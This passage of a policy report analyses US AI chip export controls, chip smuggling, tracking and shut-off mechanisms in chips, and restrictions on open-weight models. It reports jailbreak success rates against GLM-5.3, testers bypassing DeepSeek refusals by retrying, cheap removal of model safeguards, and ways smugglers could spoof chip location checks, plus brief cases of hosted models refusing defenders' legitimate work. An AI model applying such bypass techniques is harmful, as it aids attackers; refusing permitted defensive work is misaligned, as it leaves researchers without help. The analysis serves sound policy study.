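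A year later the bureau changed the performance thresholds and added measures against evasion. Companies headquartered in restricted countries now needed a licence wherever they took delivery, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Misuse of AI became an explicit concern in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It also had commercial aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called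 it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, on conditions that include capping shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justifies the change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

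The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with rented computing. Previously, Chinese companies could not buy restricted chips but could generally rent them in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant compute (a threshold equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might send chips on to China. It formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on model parameters.

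*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the November rule to fears about hacking and bioweapons, but the passage it quotes from the rule is about stopping companies from rival countries from training advanced models. The rule with the clearest AI safety aim is therefore the one the government never enforced. The controls now in force might still reduce AI misuse, but mainly as a by-product of holding back a rival.

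### How large is the black market?

In a typical smuggling operation, a company outside China orders the chips and sends them on to China. Reselling them inside China is legal, so dealers there can advertise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used evidence from both ends of the trade to estimate that, through 2025, smugglers brought into China chips with as much compute as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

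To estimate smuggling from the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips mentioned in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

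At the Chinese end, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by each dealer's yearly chip sales, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, and got a median of about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results, giving more weight to the export evidence.

The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (about 111,000), account for about 90% of the 282,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but no court has established this, and the estimate allows for the possibility that none went there.

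The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on this work, so any mistake in it would affect both estimates, and together they offer less support than two independent estimates would.

Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. They also note that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap doesn't reflect smuggling,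 because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and the figures include ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. The analysts' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data of this kind.

The best-established large case involves servers built by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers. The defendants allegedly used a front company that had no capacity to run what it bought. The indictment traces only $510 million of the servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though prosecutors allege that most of the rest went there too. In October a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun,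 pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, denies the charges.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips in Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments total roughly 500 chips, less than 0.1% of the median estimate. The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and large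 smugglers try not to leave such documents. Its more useful finding is that most of the universities and institutes have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

### Does smuggling add to the danger?

Without the controls there would be no smuggling, but the same buyers could have ordered the chips from Nvidia. Smuggling therefore mostly reduces the benefit of the controls and does not create a new danger. Smuggled chips can also resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a given budget buys only half to two-thirds as many.

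The restriction on H20 sales to China shows how tighter export controls can increase smuggling. Smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion, into China between April and July 2025, while the restriction was in force. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the restriction ended, though nobody knows whether it recovered after China blocked the H20. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the restriction, because the most sought-after chip was the B200, which Nvidia was already barred from selling to China before April.

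Smuggling causes some harms that legal sales would not. It rewards criminal networks and puts chips in the hands of buyers whom no supplier has vetted. It could also complicate a future treaty on AI, because inspectors would find it hard to verify a limit on compute if nobody knew whether a country had 300,000 undeclared chips or 1.6 million. Proposals to build tracking features into chips are one response to this predicted problem.

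### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment have opposite effects on companies such as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. When Chinese firms can't buy from Nvidia, they have to consider Huawei. But the factories Huawei needs to make its chips can't buy the best machines.

Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls create demand for Chinese chips and names Huawei and Cambricon as likely winners. This is investment commentary, and the market opening shows only how much Chinese firms might sell, since their output depends on chipmaking equipment.

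There is fairly good evidence that the equipment controls have slowed China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, is stuck with older 7-nanometre technology because the United States and its allies block better machines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The think tank assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips have high defect rates and that many developers share the supply, which both make it harder to train a very large model.

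Under the same projection, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, even though its output falls as a share of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stock of chips made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer. The firm expected that stock to run out within nine months, but expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to take over. If that forecast was right, the equipment controls have limited the quality of Chinese chips more than the quantity.

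China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and the United States put Huawei on a restricted list in 2019. China also restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed it again, which suggests that Beijing is willing to protect its chipmakers from Nvidia even without American controls. The chip controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought Huawei customers sooner, but nobody can say by how much because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

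### Do the controls make racing worse?

A developer that fears falling behind may spend less on safety. Chip controls could aggravate this fear in China by making AI look like a contest that the United States is determined to win. They could also leave Chinese developers short of chips, which would give them more reason to skip safety measures that take extra computing, such as the kind of monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face intrusion.

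The controls might instead reduce racing. If they widen American developers' lead, those developers can slow down when they find a problem without falling behind.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included both effects in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of an AI race. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. More safety slows a team down. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is just as happy for the other team to win, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and each knows how strong the other is, the leader's choice works out as:

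safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the other team would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. If chip controls increase the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33, lower than without controls. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how either the defenders or the critics of the controls could be right, depending on whether the controls increase the lead or enmity by a larger proportion.

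The model leaves out negotiation between the teams and treats each country as a single team. But the closest rivals of American developers are other American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can afford. Anthropic, for example, expected its lead with Mythos to be short. Even a large American lead over China would do little to relieve the pressure American developers put on each other.

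No study seems to have measured whether chip controls changed what any developer spends on safety. The actions of Chinese policymakers and companies can be interpreted in more than one way. China set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, before the controls, so they did not start its race. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This suggests that the controls slowed at least one leading developer. In December 2024, more than two years after the first controls, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed voluntary safety commitments. Signing takes little effort, but one would not expect it from an industry that had decided to abandon safety.

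SecureBio's biology test showed that DeepSeek-V3.1 has much weaker safeguards than the strictest American models. A chip shortage is a poor explanation, because training a model to refuse takes little compute compared with building it. Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter in two months. Different priorities or laws seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

The tone in the United States has become more hostile alongside the controls. Nanos and colleagues responded to the November rule with the words "The Intelligence War has begun". But OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026 for safety reasons, so pauses were still possible despite the rivalry with China and competition at home.

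### From a chip to an attack

For the controls to have increased biological or cyber danger, several things would have to be true:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Restricted chips reach China despite the controls | Strong: a guilty plea, trade records and dealers' listings |
| Developers use smuggled chips to build more capable models | Likely, but the public record rarely shows what buyers do with the chips |
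| Those models help attackers more than American models do | Some: weak refusals in tests of DeepSeek |
| The controls make developers cut safety work | Theory only |
| Someone carries out an attack that depended on such a model | No known case involving smuggled chips |
| The danger is greater than it would be under open sales | None |

Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so large-scale smuggling could allow a dangerous model to be built sooner. Once developers have published such a model, a hacker can run it anywhere on rented or legally bought machines, without smuggled chips. A biological attacker would also need materials and laboratory skills, which chips don't provide.

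The nuclear danger the bureau described in 2022 is more direct, because the Chinese state could use smuggled chips for weapons research without any AI model. The purchases C4ADS found make this plausible, although they do not show what the institutions did with the chips. Such use would mean that the controls had failed to reduce the risk they target, but legal sales could also supply such research.

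### Would open sales be safer?

Some advocates of open sales argue that China would stay dependent on American chips and have less reason to build its own. Nvidia would know its customers, and smugglers would lose most of their business. Relations between the US and China might also improve, which would reduce enmity in the race model.

Open sales would immediately give Chinese developers more compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even including the median estimate for smuggled chips. That share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American companies would have spent more than Chinese ones even without the controls. But Chinese buyers were paying large premiums for smuggled chips, so they clearly wanted more than they could get legally. With more chips and the same safeguards, developers such as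 DeepSeek would probably release stronger models sooner, and attackers could use those models too. Open sales would reduce the danger only if Chinese developers responded by becoming much more careful, and nothing in the record suggests that they would.

Open sales also probably would not keep China dependent on US chips. Beijing turned away the H20 when Washington offered it, and a government that expects another ban will want its own chips whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell this year. The US policy of reviewing H200 exports case by case could have tested this, but its effect on shipments was still uncertain in April 2026.

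The long-term case for open sales is better. If the controls eventually lead China to build a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad, the United States will lose its ability to restrict China's compute, even in an emergency. Beijing would also have less to lose from a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. This is mainly an argument against the controls on chips, because the controls on chipmaking equipment delay that independence.

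## Do tracking features in chips help attackers?

Some US lawmakers want to fight smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to report their location. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, warns that remote controls built into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This worry is reasonable for a shut-off switch, because one stolen key could stop data centres in many countries. It is much less convincing for a simple location check, and the main bill in Congress does not call for a switch. The risks from both features are still predictions.

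### What each mechanism needs

An advanced AI chip already holds a secret key that can prove its identity. A delay-based location check adds a timing test. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away (5 milliseconds in each direction). Several servers can narrow down the position, but only roughly.

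The chip has to protect its key and respond to the servers, but the servers can't control it. Whoever runs the check has to trust that the servers' reports are accurate and that nobody has copied the key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check works only after someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it can't detect a theft during shipping.

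A usage licence would work more like a software subscription. The issuer signs a message containing the chip's ID and an expiry date, and the chip stops or slows down if no renewal arrives in time. The chip has to store the data for checking the issuer's signature and have a clock or counter that its owner can't turn back. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a separate bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

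A chip with a remote shut-off runs normally until it receives a signed order to stop. It needs no renewals, but its owner has to trust the holder of the signing key never to lose or misuse it.

Some designs check a chip's location and restrict the chip based on the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts itself in a forbidden area. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a system that uses mobile networks and enforces the location limit in hardware.

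### How someone could attack them

Most of the attacks that designers discuss come from smugglers, who own the chip and want to defeat its tracking feature. These attacks mainly cancel the benefit of the measure. The only serious countervailing risk comes from saboteurs, who want to use the feature against chips that belong to someone else.

A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to a location check, but this only makes the chip look further away. Making it look closer takes a faster connection than the verifier expects. A verifier might assume that internet traffic covers only 100 kilometres per millisecond, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. It would then treat a 10-millisecond round trip as proof that the chip is within 500 kilometres, although a chip on a direct private fibre could be almost twice as far away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing more servers near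 high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific location.

The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. Someone who copies one chip's key can impersonate that chip from a computer in Singapore while the chip runs in China. Someone who steals a licence issuer's signing key can license any number of smuggled chips. The issuer would then have to replace the key, and honest owners might need new licences before their chips would run again. The key to a shut-off system is the most dangerous, because a thief could shut down every chip that accepts it.

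A saboteur could attack a licensing system without stealing anything, by keeping the renewal server offline. If licences last 30 days, expire at evenly spread times and can be renewed only on the last day, a three-day outage would stop about 10% of chips. If chips can renew a week early, the same outage would stop none. In a shut-off system, by contrast, blocking messages keeps the chips running, but a forged message stops them immediately.

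All of these designs add firmware that handles messages from outside, and a flaw in that code could let an attacker take control of the chip or steal the AI model running on it. But data-centre chips already run firmware that the manufacturer signs and updates, so anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could do a lot of damage today. The added risk comes from the extra code and any new powers it gives to outsiders. A location check limits both because it needs only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip.

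Manufacturers can fix a firmware flaw with an update, but a smuggler may want to reinstall the old version. Some chips have protection against this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the protection in Nvidia's H100 is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

If the firmware itself is sound, the mechanisms rank roughly as follows, from the most damaging failure to the least:

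| Mechanism | Worst likely failure | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off | A forged order stops chips in many data centres | Immediate |
| Automatic location lock | False location signals stop chips in one area | Immediate, but local |
| Renewable licence | Missing renewals stop chips as their licences expire | Days or weeks, depending on the licence |
| Location report | Smuggled chips look legal, or honest owners come under suspicion | No chip stops |

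Designers could make a shut-off system safer by requiring signatures from two separate organisations and limiting how many chips one order can reach, but it would still be the most attractive target of the four. Location reports have a different weakness because someone has to store the results. A thief or a hostile army could use a stolen register of chips to find the computing power, although large data centres are hard to hide anyway.

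### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). Reports that the act has "passed" are correct only about the committee. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the legislative record, gives the committee vote as 42 to 0 and lists passage by both chambers as pending.

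Since then, supporters have tried to attach the act to Congress's annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the plan, but the text of the combined bill was not yet public.

The act's sponsor, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, filed a full version of it for the House defence bill on 28 June. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to tell whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. This could be a delay-based location check, an audit at the data centre or a written confirmation from a trusted company. Exporters might therefore be able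 to comply without adding anything to the chip.

The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. Geofencing here means a lock that depends on location. This wording does not ban such features. Another part tells the department to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and lets it require stronger mechanisms. A future official might try to use that power to introduce licences or locks, though the department would have to assess whether they created new vulnerabilities and prioritise reducing cybersecurity risk.

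The amendment also lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention protecting the record from spies.

### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

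Nvidia published its objection soon after China's internet regulator asked the company whether its H20 chip contained a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. The United States had just allowed H20 sales to China again. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door, PC Gamer reported, and David Reber, its chief security officer, then wrote the blog post.

Reber argued that a built-in shut-off switch would be a single point of failure and a permanent flaw outside the user's control. He pointed out that Nvidia processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. His argument about single points of failure is sound, but his list of products is broader than what the current bill could affect, because Huizenga's text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres and exempts chips inside the United States. A mass shut-off could still be very harmful,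 since hospitals and banks abroad depend on services that run in data centres.

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to make this argument, because Chinese customers would avoid a chip that the US government could switch off. China's government also had a reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its question had some basis, because Foster had publicly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up only a few months earlier. Tracking features could help Huawei by making foreign buyers distrust American chips, even if no attacker ever uses them.

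The American chip industry has also been inconsistent about whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing and the company did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate where they are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 November that Nvidia will make cloud companies outside the United States use it to prove where their chips are.

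This is consistent with Nvidia's objection to shut-off switches, because Fleet Intelligence only reports information. Nvidia's post explicitly accepted optional software that the user controls. But Fleet Intelligence is no longer entirely optional for foreign cloud companies, and Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that location reporting is itself an unacceptable security risk.

### The Clipper chip

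Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government introduced in 1993. Its encryption was strong, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. For this to work, each chip had to send a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that conversation, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip checked this block and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.

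In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check relied on a checksum of only 16 bits. A random fake block therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer needed less than an hour on average to find a fake that passed, which was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for data such as email. A user who did this got the strong encryption without giving the government a way in.

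NVIDIA's post says malicious parties could have used the flaws researchers found in the Clipper chip to tamper with the system. Blaze's attack let users defeat the government's access, but it did not let a stranger listen to anyone else. The equivalent for AI chips is a smuggler faking a location, not a saboteur stopping a data centre. The greater danger to honest users was the possible theft of the stored keys. Clipper provides little evidence about how likely that was, because it attracted few users and the government gave it up within a few years. Export-grade encryption is a better precedent for sabotage, since attackers could use its weakness against people the rules were never aimed at.

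### Location checks without remote control

Designers who favour location checks reply that a check doesn't need to control the chip. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, a suspicious result leads to a video inspection or a visit, and people decide what to do next. A false alarm then takes some of an honest owner's time, whereas one that triggered an automatic lock could stop their work.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, adds that working prototypes exist for the H100 and that chips already report their temperature and power use. It objects to the trade associations' demand that someone first validate the technology at global scale, since nobody can do that without deploying it. A gradual introduction seems enough for a system that only reports data, though the associations' caution would make sense for a shut-off switch, where one mistake could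 be disastrous.

No one in the public debate has cited a case of an attacker exploiting a location, licensing or shut-off feature in an AI chip. Nvidia's post cites none, although a real attack would have been its best example, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the tricks against location checks as hypothetical. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the features are safe, because Nvidia announced its location software only a year ago and says its chips contain no shut-off switch.

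Inspections avoid the danger of adding code to chips, but smugglers can deceive inspectors too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which also requires no new chip feature. Officials there would still have to check for copied serial numbers, but a chip already in China would be hard to return in time.

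## Would limits on open-weight models move AI to less careful developers?

Chip controls do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't take it back, so some people want to restrict publication. Critics reply that users would switch to Chinese developers, who take fewer precautions. No leading country bans open-weight models, so the argument is about a hypothetical ban. A ban in the United States alone would probably achieve little because attackers could use Chinese models, but there isn't much evidence that it would increase total harm.

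### Which limits exist

An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary US scheme in which the government tests the most capable models before release. In August, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the scheme exempted open-weight models from American companies. Nine days later, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Even if the scheme now covers open-weight models, a voluntary test restricts developers much less than a ban would.

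The stricter American proposals concern Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Most private companies could still use them under that recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows developers to publish open-weight models and exempts most of these developers from some of the paperwork. The exemption does not cover models that the law classes as a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this class. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risk whether or not the model is open.

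China has proposed the most direct controls. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies must register such exports in the meantime. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. But officials told them that open releases would get automatic licences almost immediately, and the draft leaves out technology that is already public. Within a week the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). It is unclear how officials would treat an open-weight model that is very good at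 writing exploits.

### When switching increases harm

Suppose a limit stops attackers from using a model. A share d of their use moves to another supplier, where it does r times as much harm, and the rest stops. Then:

harm after the limit ÷ harm before it = d × r

Total harm rises only if d × r is greater than 1, where d is the share of use that moves to a new supplier and r is how harmful the new supplier's model is relative to the old one. If r is 1.5 and 60% of use moves, d × r is 0.9 and harm falls by 10%. If 80% moves, d × r is 1.2 and harm rises by 20%. The break-even share is about 67%. Since d can't exceed 100%, switching can cause a limit to raise total harm only if r is above 1.

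This formula covers only the limit's effect on attackers. A limit may also deprive defenders of a model. If that adds harm equal to a share c of the original total, the limit backfires when d × r + c is greater than 1. In the 60% example, the limit would backfire if c exceeded 0.1.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

American companies have already moved a lot of work to Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated this with the House's select committee on China, attributed the shift to "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance". Airbnb uses one version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company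 DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

The price difference is large enough to explain much of this. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that summarises support calls would notice the difference in price, but it would rarely run into a filter against hacking or bioweapons.

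The adoption figures are therefore poor evidence that safeguards drive users away. They do suggest that if American developers stopped publishing weights, companies that want to modify a model and run it on their own machines would have to choose a foreign one. For these companies, d could be very high, but their work is mostly harmless, so moving it would add little to the risk of attacks.

A larger market could still help Chinese developers build stronger models. But Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. That may change, because some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

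Safeguards have caused some users to switch models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused its work, and the Nigerian vaccine researcher turned to DeepSeek. Both were defenders, and two cases are too few to estimate what share of blocked users switch. Researchers would have to follow a sample of blocked users and record what they did next. Many of Fable's users probably stay, since the fallback model still gives them an answer.

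### Which models do attackers use?

Attackers use open-weight models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

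In the most serious reported case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Neither account shows that the attackers chose an open model because of a filter. They may have done so because it was cheap or because nobody could monitor them. The trade in resold access also suggests that some attackers still prefer hosted models. If so, d is below 100% for attackers too.

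### How careful are Chinese developers?

The best public comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

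GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, seems easier to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. At the lower rate, an attacker making three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the result, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of Chinese open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers just tried again a few times.

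In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders little time, since maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

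These tests compare Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, so part of the gap comes from the models being open. Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers on their own servers, but nobody can force someone who downloads a model to run one. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

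### Would any of these limits backfire?

The answer depends on what attackers would have used without the limit, which differs between the measures under discussion:

| Limit | Status | Where users would go | Likely value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing American open-weight models | Hypothetical | Chinese open-weight models | About 1 for skilled attackers, perhaps higher for beginners |
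| Ban on using Chinese models in the US | Proposed for some uses | Mostly American models | Probably below 1 |
| Filters on hosted models | In force | Open-weight models | Below or above 1 |

A ban on American open-weight models would have little effect on skilled attackers, who can strip the safeguards from American and Chinese models alike. The strongest open-weight models are already Chinese, so attackers who want the best one do not need an American model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. Beginners who use models as they come could do more harm after a ban if Chinese models refuse fewer harmful requests, but neither CAISI nor Fasano and colleagues report a comparison with current American open-weight models.

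A ban on using Chinese models would move law-abiding companies towards developers with stronger safeguards, but criminals would ignore it. It would harm defenders most, as Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. If the United States had banned Chinese models before July, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion. The House chairs' narrower proposal would avoid most of this harm, but not for defenders in the industries it covers.

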